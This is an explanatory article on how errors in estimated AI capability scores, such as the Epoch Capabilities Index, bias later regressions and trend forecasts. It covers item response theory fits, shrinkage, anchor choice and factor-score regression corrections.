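# Measurement error in AI capability scores used in later regressions and forecasts

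## What does it mean to use an estimated capability score in a second analysis?

Researchers who study AI progress often combine a model's results on many tests into a single capability score, then use that score as data in another analysis. They fit trends to the scores over time, or relate them to the computing power used in training or to what the models cost. Each score is an estimate, with some error because the test results behind it are limited and uneven. Statisticians call the general problem measurement error in regression. Psychologists and educational researchers, who also infer abilities from test results, have worked on it for about a century.

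The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a public score from the research group Epoch AI, is a typical example. It combines results on dozens of benchmarks into one score per model, with an interval around most scores. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for marking the answers, and the result is usually the share of tasks that a model solves. In the data of 1 September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro scores 161.7 (90% interval 159.0 to 164.9), and the original GPT-4 of March 2023 scores 126.2 (120.8 to 130.1). Epoch AI then fits straight lines to the scores, against release date, of models that had the highest score on release. The line rises by 14 points a year for 13 reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and by 6 points a year for ten earlier models without that ability.

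First, a measurement model estimates ability scores from benchmark results. Then a second-stage model, in this case a straight line, uses those scores as its data. ("Model" on its own means an AI model.) An ordinary least-squares fit uses only the central scores and ignores the interval around each one. Many analysts do only this, but Epoch AI accounts for the uncertainty by repeating the fit on 500 resampled versions of the scores.

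### From benchmark results to one score

Jo and Wilson (2026), in *Position*, argue that a benchmark result is evidence of capability only under some theory of how capability produces results. Truong and Koyejo (2025), in *AI Measurement Science*, illustrate the point with a thermometer. Anyone can read the height of the mercury, but that height measures temperature only because physicists understand how mercury expands with heat. For an AI model, the counterpart of temperature is latent ability, which nobody observes directly and which explains why some models do better than others across many tests.

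The simplest theory of this kind is the one-factor model:

result = c + bθ + noise

The symbol θ stands for the model's latent ability, c for the benchmark's average level and b for its loading, meaning how strongly results on that benchmark respond to ability. Each benchmark has its own c and b, but a given AI model has the same θ in every equation. A straight line suits percentages badly, since they cannot fall below 0 or rise above 100. Item response theory, which grew out of educational testing, therefore uses an S-shaped logistic curve:

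expected result = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − d)))

The difficulty d is the ability at which the expected result is 50%. The slope a, called discrimination in psychometrics, sets how steeply the expected result rises around that point. In education, the curve usually gives the chance of answering one question correctly. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, apply it to a model's percentage score on a whole benchmark, as Epoch AI does for the ECI. Ho and colleagues concede that no single number can fully represent what a model can do, and chose one mainly for simplicity.

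The curve makes it possible to compare models that have never taken the same test. In an Epoch AI listing of results on three mathematics benchmarks, Mistral 7B solves 54% of GSM8K, a set of school word problems, and DeepSeek-R1 solves 53% of OTIS Mock AIME, a set of competition problems. Neither has a listed result on the other's benchmark, but other models have results on both. GPT-4 solves 92% of the school problems and 1% of the competition problems, and GPT-4o mini solves 91% and 7%. The competition problems must therefore be much harder. Based on these results and others from further benchmarks, DeepSeek-R1 scores 138 on the ECI and Mistral 7B scores 112.

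An analyst who knows a benchmark's difficulty, d, and slope, a, can estimate a model's ability from its result on that benchmark. If p is the result as a proportion, the ability is d + ln(p / (1 − p)) / a. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives WeirdML and ARC-AGI the same difficulty, 145.4, but different slopes, 0.08 and 0.21. If one model has only a WeirdML result of 59% and another has only an ARC-AGI result of 65%, the formula gives abilities of about 149.9 and 148.3. The model with the lower percentage gets the higher estimate because WeirdML's curve is flatter, so a model needs more ability to score the same distance above 50%.

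The arithmetic also shows how error gets into a score. If the WeirdML result had been five percentage points lower because of the particular questions chosen or the wording of the prompt, the first model's estimate would have dropped by 2.5 points, enough to put it behind the second. A five-point drop in the ARC-AGI result would have lowered the second model's estimate by only 1.0. A real score averages over several benchmarks, which reduces this kind of error but doesn't eliminate it.

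The numbers on the scale are a convention. As Ho and colleagues point out, adding a constant to every ability and difficulty leaves the predicted results unchanged, and so does multiplying them all by a constant and dividing the slopes by it. Analysts therefore set the scale with anchors, which are benchmarks or models whose values they fix. Ho and colleagues give the WinoGrande benchmark a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. Epoch AI places Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so a trend of 14 points a year is seven-tenths of the distance between those two models each year. Epoch AI's *FAQ* cautions that points do not translate linearly into benchmark accuracy. Going from 140 to 150 adds about 20 percentage points to the expected result on WeirdML and 47 on ARC-AGI.

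### Outcome, predictor and selection criterion

In a regression that estimates a trend over time, the capability score is the outcome. This is true of the ECI lines and of the main trend in Ho and colleagues, who find that the best models gained 0.55 units a year on the paper's own scale, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 0.67. The score is also the outcome in a regression of capability on training compute.

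Other studies use the score as a predictor. Ho and colleagues use it to predict a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long a person would need, that the model completes at a given success rate. Their fitted line predicts the logarithm of the time horizon as 3.69 times capability minus 4.58. In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) regresses the logarithm of a model's posted price on its capability score and a separate effect for each month. Zhu includes the score to hold quality constant, and is mainly interested in the month effects, which show how prices change once quality is held fixed. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) uses capability and price together to help explain demand for competing models, and explicitly warns in its discussion of results that the capability measure contains error.

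The score's third role, as a selection criterion, is easier to overlook because the selection happens before anyone fits a regression. An analyst who studies the frontier, the sequence of models that had the highest estimated capability when they were released, uses the scores to decide which models belong to it. The margins can be small relative to the uncertainty in the scores. GPT-5 Pro is on Epoch AI's frontier because its score of 150.3 exceeds GPT-5's by 0.3, but its 90% interval runs from 148.9 to 152.5.

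Revisions to scores can reverse the order of two models. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* uses an earlier set of scores, with Gemini 3 Pro at 154.0 and GPT-5.2, released about three weeks later, at 152.0. By those scores, GPT-5.2 never reached the frontier. The September 2026 scores are 153.1 and 153.3 respectively, which would have put GPT-5.2 on the frontier if OpenAI had not released the higher-scoring GPT-5.2 Pro on the same day. A frontier trend such as Epoch AI's uses the same scores both to select the models and as the outcome.

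### True ability, error and two kinds of score

To work out what error does to any of these analyses, one needs an assumption about how it behaves. The usual starting point is classical error:

estimate = truth + independent noise

The noise in the score must average zero at every level of true ability, a condition that *Generalized measurement error* traces to the early statisticians Karl Pearson and Charles Spearman. *Regression dilution bias* explains that when the score is a predictor in a regression, the standard treatment also requires the error to be non-differential. Among AI models of equal true ability, the score must carry no further information about the outcome.

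Jo and Wilson doubt that AI systems meet the classical assumption. Rephrasing a question, changing the sampling settings or altering the surrounding prompt can shift a model's results systematically, and these shifts may not average out. Their objection limits how far the classical results apply to AI, but the classical case is still the natural baseline because its consequences can be worked out exactly.

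How much the noise matters depends on how much the models truly differ. When the scores have classical error, their reliability is the variance of true ability divided by the variance of the scores. Suppose that true ability has mean 0 and variance 1 across a large population of models, and that the measurement model adds noise with variance 0.25, a standard deviation of 0.5. The scores then have variance 1.25 and a reliability of 1 / 1.25 = 0.8. This is a fairly favourable case, since the simulations in *Regression analysis with categorized regression calibrated exposure* use a reliability of 0.8 to represent modest measurement error and 0.2 to represent rather large error.

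A score's reliability depends on the population of models, so it can change when the sample does. The same amount of noise lowers reliability more when the models are similar in strength. For example, if true capability and noise each have a variance of 0.25, the reliability is 0.5.

Suppose the benchmark results of one model from the original population, on their own, indicate an ability of 2.0. That figure is its unshrunken score. Unshrunken scores are meant to match each model's true ability on average. They include maximum-likelihood estimates, which pick the ability that makes the observed results most probable, and the Bartlett score of factor analysis, which *Factor Score Regression With Social Relations Model Components* describes as a conditionally unbiased estimator.

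But 2.0 is an unusually high score in a population with mean 0, and models with unusually high scores tend to have had some luck. A shrunken score allows for this by pulling the estimate towards the population mean:

shrunken score = mean + weight × (unshrunken score − mean)

weight = true variance / (true variance + error variance)

With the numbers above, the weight is 0.8, the same as the reliability, so the model's shrunken score is 0.8 × 2.0 = 1.6. If ability and noise are both normally distributed, 1.6 is also the posterior mean, the average of the abilities that are plausible given the benchmark results and what is known about the population.

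| | Unshrunken | Shrunken |
|---|---|---|
| Score of the example model | 2.0 | 1.6 |
| Average true ability of models with that score | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| Average score of models whose true ability is 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.28 |
| Variance of the scores across the population | 1.25 | 0.80 |
| Average squared error of the scores | 0.25 | 0.20 |

Which column to use depends on the purpose. The shrunken score is closer to the truth on average, so it is the better guess about a single model. But it understates the ability of truly strong models, overstates that of weak ones, and varies less across the population than true ability does. Epidemiologists who study radiation doses, as in *Shared Dosimetry Error in Epidemiological Dose-Response Analyses*, distinguish classical error, where estimates scatter around the truth, from Berkson error, where the truth scatters around the estimate. Unshrunken scores have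 classical error, while shrunken scores have Berkson error if the analyst has the population mean and the two variances right.

Both kinds of score are in use, and a method's name does not always show which kind it produces. The regression factor score, which *Generalized Linear Factor Score Regression* identifies as the best linear predictor of the underlying factor, is shrunken. So are the ability estimates in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026), which scores language models on safety benchmarks and assumes beforehand that abilities follow a standard normal distribution. The ECI is not shrunken towards a population average, even though it is a posterior mean, because Epoch AI uses a flat prior over a wide range of possible capabilities.

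Unlike in the example, the precision of real scores also varies from model to model. Across 782 models, the standard errors of Zhu's scores range from 0.033 to 3.337, with a median of 0.135. With Zhu's main estimate of the true variance, 0.275, the formula gives a weight of 0.94 at the median standard error and 0.02 at the largest. A model with plenty of informative results therefore keeps nearly all of its distance from its group's average, while a model with very poor data gets a score close to that average.

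An analyst who puts either kind of score into a second-stage model as if it were true ability is using plug-in estimation. This can fail in two ways. The second-stage estimate may be biased, meaning that if the whole exercise were repeated many times from the benchmark results onwards, the average slope would differ from the slope for true ability. Its interval may also be too narrow, so that a nominal 95% interval would contain the true slope in fewer than 95% of those repetitions.

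## How are capability scores estimated from AI benchmarks, and how uncertain are they?

The harm from plug-in estimation depends on how large the errors in the scores are, how much they vary between models, and whether one model's error is related to another's. The fitting procedure largely determines these properties. Epoch AI has used two main procedures for the ECI. The first, which Ho and colleagues describe, finds the single set of values that best fits the benchmark results. The second is Bayesian and produces thousands of sets of values that are plausible given the results. Both use the logistic curve, and both must estimate abilities, difficulties and slopes at the same time because none of them are known in advance.

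### The first fit: least squares

Ho and colleagues fitted the curve to 1,324 results from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Some results came from Epoch AI's own tests, which use a consistent set-up. The rest came from outside sources, where the software around the model often varied. Even after the researchers left out models with results on three benchmarks or fewer, the average model had only 7.4 results, and only 19% of the possible pairs of model and benchmark had a result.

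The procedure starts with every ability and difficulty at 0 and every slope at 1. It then adjusts them to make the following quantity, the loss, as small as possible:

loss = sum of (observed result − expected result)² + penalty

The L2 penalty has a strength of 0.1. It grows with the squares of the estimated values, which keeps them from becoming extreme when there is little evidence. It has the same effect as a normal prior, so if it applies to the abilities as well as the slopes, it shrinks the scores slightly.

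Least squares gives every result equal weight, so missing a result by five percentage points adds the same amount to the loss whether the benchmark is usually erratic or consistent. It also produces one best value for each parameter, with no measure of uncertainty.

To add error bars, Ho and colleagues moved a model's ability away from its best-fit value until the loss had risen by 5%. They call this a sensitivity analysis, and it shows how quickly the fit gets worse. A sampling interval would instead show how far the estimate would typically move if the researchers collected new results with new random noise. The cut-off for such an interval must depend on the amount of noise in the data, and a fixed 5% does not.

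A rough calculation suggests that the published bars are almost four times too long for 95% intervals. If we ignore the penalty and assume that the noise is independent and equally large for every result, a standard 95% interval ends where the sum of squares has risen by 3.84 times the noise variance. With 1,324 results and 253 free parameters, that is about 0.36%. The published bars end at a rise of 5%, which lies about 7.3 standard errors from the estimate, compared with 1.96 for the 95% interval.

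These error bars would also respond to new data in the wrong way. If someone doubled the dataset by adding results for other models on other benchmarks, the total loss would roughly double. A 5% rise would then be twice as large in absolute terms, and the original model's error bar would grow by about 40%, even though the evidence on that model had not become weaker. An analyst who needs standard errors for a second-stage model therefore cannot get them by rescaling these bars.

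### The current fit: a Bayesian model

Epoch AI switched from a bootstrap to a Bayesian model in autumn 2026. The bootstrap, which it still used for its trend lines of 1 September, refits the measurement model many times to resampled data and takes the spread of the results as the uncertainty. Alexander Barry and Emilia Álvarez published the report on the new method on 4 November, according to Barry's author page on Epoch AI's site (*Alexander Barry*). Barry (2026) writes in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* that the aims were better-justified estimates of uncertainty and direct comparisons between models.

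The new procedure starts from the same logistic curve, which gives an expected result μ for each model on each benchmark. It then treats the observed result as a random draw from a beta distribution around μ. Beta distributions suit percentages because they cover only the range between 0 and 1. The spread follows this rule:

standard deviation = 2σ√(μ(1 − μ))

Here σ is the benchmark's noise level. If σ is 0.1, results typically fall within about 10 percentage points of an expected 50%, within 6 points of an expected 90%, and within 2 points of an expected 99%. The procedure estimates a separate σ for each benchmark from how closely its results follow the curve. It therefore gives less weight to noisier benchmarks, which the least-squares fit does not do.

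In this model, "noise" includes both luck with particular questions and any real strength or weakness that a single ability score cannot represent. Ho and colleagues found, for example, that several Claude models did better than their overall ability predicted on the coding benchmark SWE-Bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, which involves images. The Bayesian model would count both differences as noise.

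Epoch AI also sets priors, which describe what values are plausible before anyone looks at the results. Abilities and difficulties have flat priors from −50 to 50 on a raw scale. On a benchmark with a slope of 1, five extra units of ability raise the expected result from 50% to 99.3%, so this range is far wider than is needed to fit the data. Slopes and noise levels have hierarchical priors, which means the procedure estimates a typical value across all benchmarks and pulls the estimates for benchmarks with few results towards it.

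A sampling algorithm then produces at least 4,000 draws. Each draw contains an ability for every model and a difficulty, slope and noise level for every benchmark. Epoch AI converts each draw to the ECI scale. A model's published score is its average over the draws, and its 90% interval runs from the 5th to the 95th percentile.

An analyst can estimate the probability that one model is more capable than another as the share of draws in which the first model's ability is higher. If the two models' intervals overlap, the intervals alone are not enough to calculate this probability, because the two abilities may be correlated across draws. Separate intervals also omit these correlations when a second-stage model uses many scores at once.

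However, neither the methodology page nor Epoch AI's *Overview* of the index mentions a release of the joint draws. The overview does link to public code, and Epoch AI lists every prior and the sampler settings, so an analyst with the same data could generate new draws. Researchers at the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab did something close to this in *A Four Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026), where they rebuilt an earlier Bayesian version by Barry. Their scores differ somewhat from Epoch AI's, partly because they used more benchmarks and added human test-takers.

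Because the ability prior is flat, the scores should behave roughly like unshrunken estimates, although this is an inference from the method and Epoch AI does not say so. A flat prior gives the posterior the same shape as the likelihood, and if that shape is fairly symmetric, the posterior mean is close to the maximum-likelihood estimate.

The match is less close for models whose results are mostly near 0% or 100%. A very high result is much stronger evidence against low ability than against extremely high ability, so the distribution has a long upper tail, which raises its mean. Such a score can be too extreme, which is the opposite of shrinkage. The hierarchical priors also affect the distances between models indirectly, by shrinking the slopes.

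### Why some scores are much more precise than others

In the data that Epoch AI used on 1 September 2026, some capability scores are estimated more precisely than others. The uncertainty intervals for these scores come from the bootstrap, so the Bayesian intervals will differ somewhat.

| Model | Score | 90% interval | Width |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 149.6 | 148.6 to 150.8 | 2.3 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 162.5 | 159.3 to 165.8 | 6.4 |
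| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 126.2 | 120.8 to 130.1 | 9.3 |
| StableLM-Tuned-Alpha-7B | 54.3 | 32.6 to 71.8 | 39.2 |

The capability score for StableLM-Tuned-Alpha-7B, a small model from April 2023, has an uncertainty interval 17 times as wide as GPT-5.1's, which implies an error variance almost 300 times as large. A later regression or forecast that assumes equal error for every score would greatly misstate the error in both.

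Some intervals are also lopsided, so a single standard error cannot describe them well. Qwen3-Max scores 143.8, with an interval that extends 3.3 points below the score and 14.0 above it. For the December 2024 version of Gemini 2.0 Flash, the interval extends 10.8 points below the score and only 1.8 above it.

Saturation is one reason for low precision. A benchmark works like a sensor that is accurate over only part of its range. Near 0% and 100% the logistic curve is almost flat, so, as Epoch AI notes, models with very different abilities get similar results. To turn the scatter in a result into uncertainty about ability, one divides it by the steepness of the curve at that point:

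uncertainty in ability = standard deviation of the result / (slope × μ(1 − μ))

The table below applies this to a benchmark with ARC-AGI's slope of 0.21 and assumes a noise level of 0.1, the centre of Epoch AI's prior for a typical benchmark. The last column shows the result if the scatter stays at 10 percentage points everywhere, which is closer to the least-squares assumption.

| Expected result | Uncertainty with beta noise (ECI points) | Uncertainty with constant noise (ECI points) |
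|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| 90% | 3.2 | 5.3 |
| 95% | 4.4 | 10.0 |
| 99% | 9.6 | 48.1 |

Results scatter less near the ceiling, but the curve flattens faster than the scatter shrinks. So even with beta noise, a result of 99% leaves five times as much uncertainty about ability as a result of 50%. The formula is approximate and works poorly at the extremes, where the uncertainty is also asymmetric. WeirdML has a flatter curve, so a result of 50% there would leave an uncertainty of 5.0 points at the same noise level.

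Epoch AI limits the problem by including a model only if at least four of its results lie between 10% and 90%. For each included model, it also keeps all other results, even perfect ones. A beta distribution cannot produce a result of exactly 0% or 100%, so Epoch AI first clips such results to 0.1% and 99.9%.

Tim H (2026), in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped*, reports that the capability scores depend on where perfect results are clipped. Under the beta distribution, an observed result p affects the estimated ability through its log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), which have no upper limit. The log-odds are 4.6 for a result of 99%, 6.9 for 99.9% and 9.2 for 99.99%, so moving the clipping point by less than one percentage point can change how much a perfect result raises the estimated ability. The published interval treats the clipping point as fixed and does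 not include this uncertainty.

Intervals are also wider for models with few benchmark results. If one score near 50% on a benchmark with ARC-AGI's slope leaves an uncertainty of 1.9 points, four independent scores like it leave 0.95 and sixteen leave 0.48. Most models have far fewer than sixteen results. In *A Four Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index*, the average test-taker has about six, and only 6% of the possible pairs of test-taker and benchmark have a result. That dataset is sparser than Ho and colleagues' partly because it lists each thinking-effort setting of a model as a separate test-taker.

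Coverage also depends on the type of model. In the discussion of Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a team member said that the team prioritizes frontier models, "so coverage for smaller models is spottier". The intervals for small models in the September data are often wide, but these models also tend to have low scores, which causes separate problems.

The Policy Lab's rebuild shows how little the data can determine about such models. It divides ability into four skills, so it has to estimate more from the same sparse results than the ECI does. Even with extra assumptions about which test-takers should do better, four of the ten runs reached a different answer from the other six. The two answers fit the benchmark results equally well but placed 18 AI models, all older or small, differently on one of the skills.

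The mix of benchmarks matters as much as their number. Models have results mainly on benchmarks from their own period. In the Policy Lab's data, the eight benchmarks most typical of older question-answering tests have no results from any model released after mid-2024. The estimated gap between GPT-4 and a 2026 model therefore depends on a chain of models in between that share benchmarks with both sides, and each link adds some error. Epoch AI points out that a wider range of benchmark difficulties makes the estimates more precise.

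### How one benchmark's error spreads to many scores

Capability scores also depend on each benchmark's estimated difficulty and slope. Every model that took the benchmark is scored with the same estimates, so errors in them cause shared score error. The errors described so far could be independent, with each model lucky or unlucky on its own tests.

If the estimated difficulty of ARC-AGI is 3 points too high, the ability implied by any result on ARC-AGI is also 3 points too high. A model scored on ARC-AGI and three other equally informative benchmarks therefore gets a score 0.75 points too high. This error cancels when comparing models scored on the same benchmarks, but it overstates their ability by 0.75 points relative to models that were not tested on ARC-AGI.

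A wrong slope changes the estimated gap between models. Suppose WeirdML's true slope is 0.07 but the estimate is 0.08. A result of 80% should place a model 19.8 points above the benchmark's difficulty, but the estimated slope places it only 17.3 points above, which is 2.5 points too low. A model with a result of 20% is placed 2.5 points too high, so on this benchmark the gap between the two models looks 5 points too small.

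Errors like these are most likely for new benchmarks. Most models do badly on a benchmark when it first appears, and low results make its difficulty hard to estimate. Ho and colleagues think their method somewhat overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks for this reason. The models tested on those benchmarks are mostly recent, so such an error can raise many of their capability scores together, although results near 0% have little effect on the estimates.

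Epoch AI's own work shows signs of this dependence. A standard version of its sampler needs about 12,000 draws per chain because, according to Epoch AI, abilities, difficulties and slopes are strongly correlated. A model's score can also change without new tests of that model when Epoch AI adds results for other models, because the new results alter the estimated difficulties and slopes.

A standard error that treats difficulties and slopes as known omits the uncertainty from estimating them. For test scores in psychometrics, *Standard errors of estimated latent variable scores with estimated structural parameters* (2008) gives a formula that includes this uncertainty without a bootstrap or Bayesian sampling. The derivation assumes many questions and test-takers, though simulations suggested that the formula also works with fewer.

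The Bayesian ECI includes uncertainty about benchmark difficulties and slopes, because these vary from draw to draw along with the abilities. But each published interval combines shared and independent error in a single width, so an analyst cannot tell from the intervals alone whether errors would cancel when comparing two models or average out across many.

### What pinning the anchors does

The two anchor models create another kind of shared error. In every draw, Epoch AI stretches and shifts the raw scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores exactly 130 and GPT-5 exactly 150. With C for a raw ability, the conversion is:

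score = 130 + 20 × (C of the model − C of Claude 3.5 Sonnet) / (C of GPT-5 − C of Claude 3.5 Sonnet)

Neither anchor has an interval, because its score is the same in every draw. The benchmarks still measure these two models imperfectly. Their raw abilities vary from draw to draw, and the conversion passes that variation on to the scores of all the other models.

For small errors, the amount depends on where a model sits on the scale. Let t be its distance from Claude 3.5 Sonnet as a fraction of the gap between the anchors, so that t is 0 at a score of 130, 0.5 at 140 and 1 at 150. With all errors in ECI points:

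error in score = model's own error − (1 − t) × Claude 3.5 Sonnet's error − t × GPT-5's error

If the two anchors had independent errors with a standard deviation of 1 point each, they would add an error with a standard deviation of 0.7 points to a score of 140. That standard deviation would be 1.7 points at Claude Fable 5's score of 162.5 and 6.1 points at StableLM-Tuned-Alpha-7B's score of 54.3. The increase occurs because the conversion magnifies one anchor's error when a score lies outside the range between the anchors. An error in GPT-5's raw ability also shifts all scores above 130 in the same direction, with larger shifts at higher scores, so it can change the slope of a trend line.

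In practice the errors are not independent. GPT-5.1 came out three months after GPT-5 and has a very similar score, and the two probably share many benchmarks. An error in a shared benchmark's difficulty shifts both models' raw abilities in the same direction, and much of it cancels when the conversion compares them. This probably helps explain why GPT-5.1 has such a narrow interval. The interval describes its position relative to the anchors, which is easier to estimate for a model close to an anchor than for a distant one.

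The frontier has since moved further from the upper anchor. In November 2026, Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Claude Fable 5.2 had scored a record 174, 24 points above that anchor. In the example with independent errors of 1 point, the anchors alone would add 2.5 points of error at that distance. Epoch AI may choose new anchors as the index grows. Moving the upper anchor to a model from 2026 would probably narrow the intervals at the frontier and widen those around GPT-5, even though the benchmark results would be the same.

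## When does plugging in a score bias the slope?

Errors in capability scores do not always bias a later regression. The result depends on whether the score is the predictor or the outcome, and on whether it is shrunken. Both matter because a least-squares slope is a ratio. For a predictor x and an outcome y,

slope = Cov(x, y) / Var(x)

The covariance, Cov, measures how much two quantities vary together, and Var is the variance. *Factor Score Path Analysis* explains that two-step regressions give biased slopes because the variances and covariances of the scores differ from those of the latent abilities the scores estimate.

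### The four basic cases

In the running example, true ability θ has a variance of 1 and the noise u has a variance of 0.25. The unshrunken score, θ + u, therefore has a variance of 1.25 and a reliability of 0.8. Suppose that some outcome y, such as the logarithm of a model's price, depends on true ability:

y = α + βθ + e

Here e stands for everything else that affects y. If the noise in the score is unrelated to both θ and e, the covariance between the score and y is the same as the covariance between θ and y, which is β. With many models, a regression of y on the unshrunken score gives

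slope = β / 1.25 = 0.8β

Noise doesn't change the covariance between score and outcome, the slope's numerator, but it increases the variance of the scores, the denominator. When two models' scores differ by 1, their true abilities differ by only 0.8 on average, because part of the gap is noise, so their outcomes differ by only 0.8β on average. *Correcting Bias When Using Latent Regressors* (Jerzak and Jessee, 2025) gives the general rule for this bias, called attenuation, which is that classical error multiplies the slope by the reliability.

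The shrunken score, 0.8(θ + u), has a covariance of 0.8β with y and a variance of 0.8² × 1.25 = 0.8. The slope is 0.8β / 0.8 = β, the correct value, because models whose shrunken scores differ by 1 also differ by 1 in true ability on average.

Now let ability be the outcome and release date the predictor x:

θ = α + γx + e

If the noise is unrelated to release date x, the unshrunken score has the same covariance with x as θ does. The analyst knows the dates exactly, so the slope's denominator, the variance of x, contains no error either, and the slope is γ. Shrinking the scores towards one global mean, however, multiplies every model's distance from that mean by 0.8, so the slope falls to 0.8γ.

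The table gives each estimated slope as a multiple of the true one. It also includes standardised scores, which are unshrunken scores rescaled to a variance of 1.

| Role of the score | Unshrunken | Shrunken towards one global mean | Standardised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictor | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.89 |
| Outcome | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.89 |

Jerzak and Jessee, who work on political measures such as ideology and democracy, note that researchers routinely standardise latent scores and typically overlook how this changes the bias. Dividing the scores by √1.25 undoes part of their exaggerated spread, so the slope on a standardised predictor is multiplied by the square root of the reliability, here 0.89. The same factor applies when the standardised score is the outcome, if the analyst reads the slope in standard deviations of true ability. Epoch AI instead sets the ECI's scale with two anchor models, so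 the slope on an ECI predictor is multiplied by the full reliability, apart from any error in the estimated gap between the anchors.

The ECI is roughly unshrunken, so it suits the trend lines that Epoch AI fits against release date, but using it to predict something else would bias the regression slope toward zero. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues' shrunken scores on safety benchmarks are suitable as predictors in a regression, but fitting them against time would understate the trend.

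Attenuation depends on the sample because reliability does. Claude Fable 5's 90% interval is 6.4 points wide, which implies a standard error of about 1.9 ECI points. If every model had that much error and true abilities had a standard deviation of 15 points, the reliability would be 0.98 and an analyst could ignore the problem. In a sample of models with similar abilities, where the standard deviation was 3 points, the reliability would be 0.70.

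### Conditions behind the four results

The derivations assume that the noise in the score is unrelated to the other variable in the regression. This can fail if the two variables share benchmarks. For example, a coding score might be regressed on a general capability score that uses some of the same coding tests. A model that does well on those tests by chance then gets too high a value for both scores, which adds to their covariance. If the true slope is zero, the true predictor has variance 1, and identical noise with variance 0.25 enters both scores, the estimated slope would be 0.25 / 1.25 = 0.2. When the score is the outcome and release date is the predictor, errors that vary with release date can bias the slope, such as overestimated difficulties for the newest benchmarks.

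Unequal precision complicates the regression whether the score is the predictor or the outcome. When an unshrunken score is the predictor, its reliability depends on the average error variance across models, which a few very imprecise scores can dominate. If 99 models had the median standard error in Zhu's data and one had the largest, the estimated slope over all 100 would be 0.68 times its true value, using Zhu's main estimate of the true variance. Dropping the imprecise model would raise that to 0.94.

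When a shrunken score is the outcome, unequal precision can create a gap between equally capable groups. Suppose two groups of models both have a true average ability of 1.0, and scores are shrunk toward an overall mean of 0. One group has results on many benchmarks, so its shrinkage weight is 0.95, while the other has few results and a weight of 0.5. Their average shrunken scores are 0.95 and 0.50, and a regression would show a gap of 0.45. An analyst who compares small models with better-tested frontier models should check for this.

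When the score is the outcome in a regression, the bias also depends on which mean the measurement model shrinks the scores towards. Suppose it shrinks each score towards the average ability of models released at the same time. The average score at each date is then correct, and so is the trend over time. But the scores still understate ability differences between models released at the same time, so a regression on another variable, such as training compute, would remain biased unless the measurement model also accounted for that variable.

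The National Assessment of Educational Progress, a large US testing programme, has the same feature. Jacob and Rothstein (2016), in *The Measurement of Student Ability in Modern Assessment Systems*, explain that its scores depend on both students' answers and their background characteristics, including race and gender. Two students who give identical answers can therefore receive different scores. The adjustment leaves the gap between the average scores of black and white students intact, but it can bias many secondary analyses. Other testing programmes ignore background and report ordinary posterior means, which Jacob and Rothstein consider unsuitable as dependent variables.

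### When both variables are latent

Psychologists often regress one latent trait on another, and AI researchers could do the same with abilities such as coding and general reasoning. Suppose separate sets of tests measure the two abilities, each set has a reliability of 0.8, and the true slope is γ.

| Outcome score | Predictor score | Estimated slope |
|---|---|---|
| Unshrunken | Unshrunken | 0.80γ |
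| Shrunken | Shrunken | 0.80γ |
| Unshrunken | Shrunken | γ |
| Shrunken | Unshrunken | 0.64γ |

Using the same kind of score for both variables biases the slope, whether or not the scores are shrunken. With unshrunken scores, the estimated slope is the true slope times the predictor's reliability. With shrunken scores, the predictor causes no bias, but the outcome does, and the true slope is multiplied by the outcome's reliability instead. The two estimates match here only because both reliabilities are 0.8.

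Skrondal and Laake proved the general version in 2001. According to *Two-stage Estimation of Latent Variable Regression Models* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2026), they showed that an analyst gets consistent slopes by using regression factor scores for the explanatory variables and Bartlett scores for the responses. A consistent estimate approaches the true value as the sample grows. The proof covers linear measurement models with continuous test results, including cases with several explanatory variables.

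Liu and colleagues checked the result in a simulation with a true slope of 0.6, generating 500 datasets at each of several sample sizes. Each of the two latent variables had five continuous indicators, which gave both Bartlett and regression scores a reliability of 0.86. With 100 people per dataset, using Bartlett scores for both variables gave slopes 14% too low on average, and using regression scores for both gave slopes 15% too low, close to the 14% that the reliability predicts. Simple averages of the five indicators had a reliability of 0.81 and gave slopes 19% too low. Skrondal and Laake's combination gave slopes that were off by only 1%.

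Doubling the sample to 200 did not reduce the bias. Slopes were 15% too low with either kind of factor score and 20% too low with simple averages. A larger sample makes the estimates more precise, but they still center on the wrong slope. Likewise, adding more AI models to a regression would not reduce the attenuation, but adding more benchmark results per model would.

In the same simulation, with 100 people, Skrondal and Laake's combination still overstated the regression's residual variance by 36%, because that variance includes the noise in the Bartlett outcome scores. Liu and colleagues warn that an effect size calculated from that variance, such as the standardised slope, would be misleading.

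Devlieger, Mayer and Rosseel compared four methods in 2016: regression scores throughout, Bartlett scores throughout, Skrondal and Laake's combination, and Croon's correction, which adjusts the covariances but not the scores. *Factor Score Path Analysis* reports that Croon's method gave unbiased slopes in finite samples and, with large samples, was about as efficient and powerful as fitting the measurement model and the regression together. In *Consistent Factor Score Regression*, Bogaert, Loh and Rosseel (2026) advise researchers to avoid uncorrected regressions on either regression or Bartlett scores.

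The evidence for plugging in scores is more favourable when only the predictor is latent. *Generalized Linear Factor Score Regression* covers 3,780 simulated conditions, with 1,000 datasets per condition and 50 to 1,000 observations per dataset. The outcome was observed and was continuous, binary or a count, while the predictors were scores for two latent factors. Regression scores generally gave the least biased slopes and standard errors, and mostly outperformed simple and weighted sums of the test results.

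The simple theory can fail for outcomes when the measurement model is more complicated. In *Factor Score Regression With Social Relations Model Components*, each rating of one family member by another reflects several overlapping latent effects, such as the rater's general tendencies and the family's overall climate. Regression scores for these effects worked well as predictors in the simulations, but when the effects were outcomes, neither regression nor Bartlett scores could adequately replace a full joint model. A capability score that splits ability into several overlapping skills could have a similar problem.

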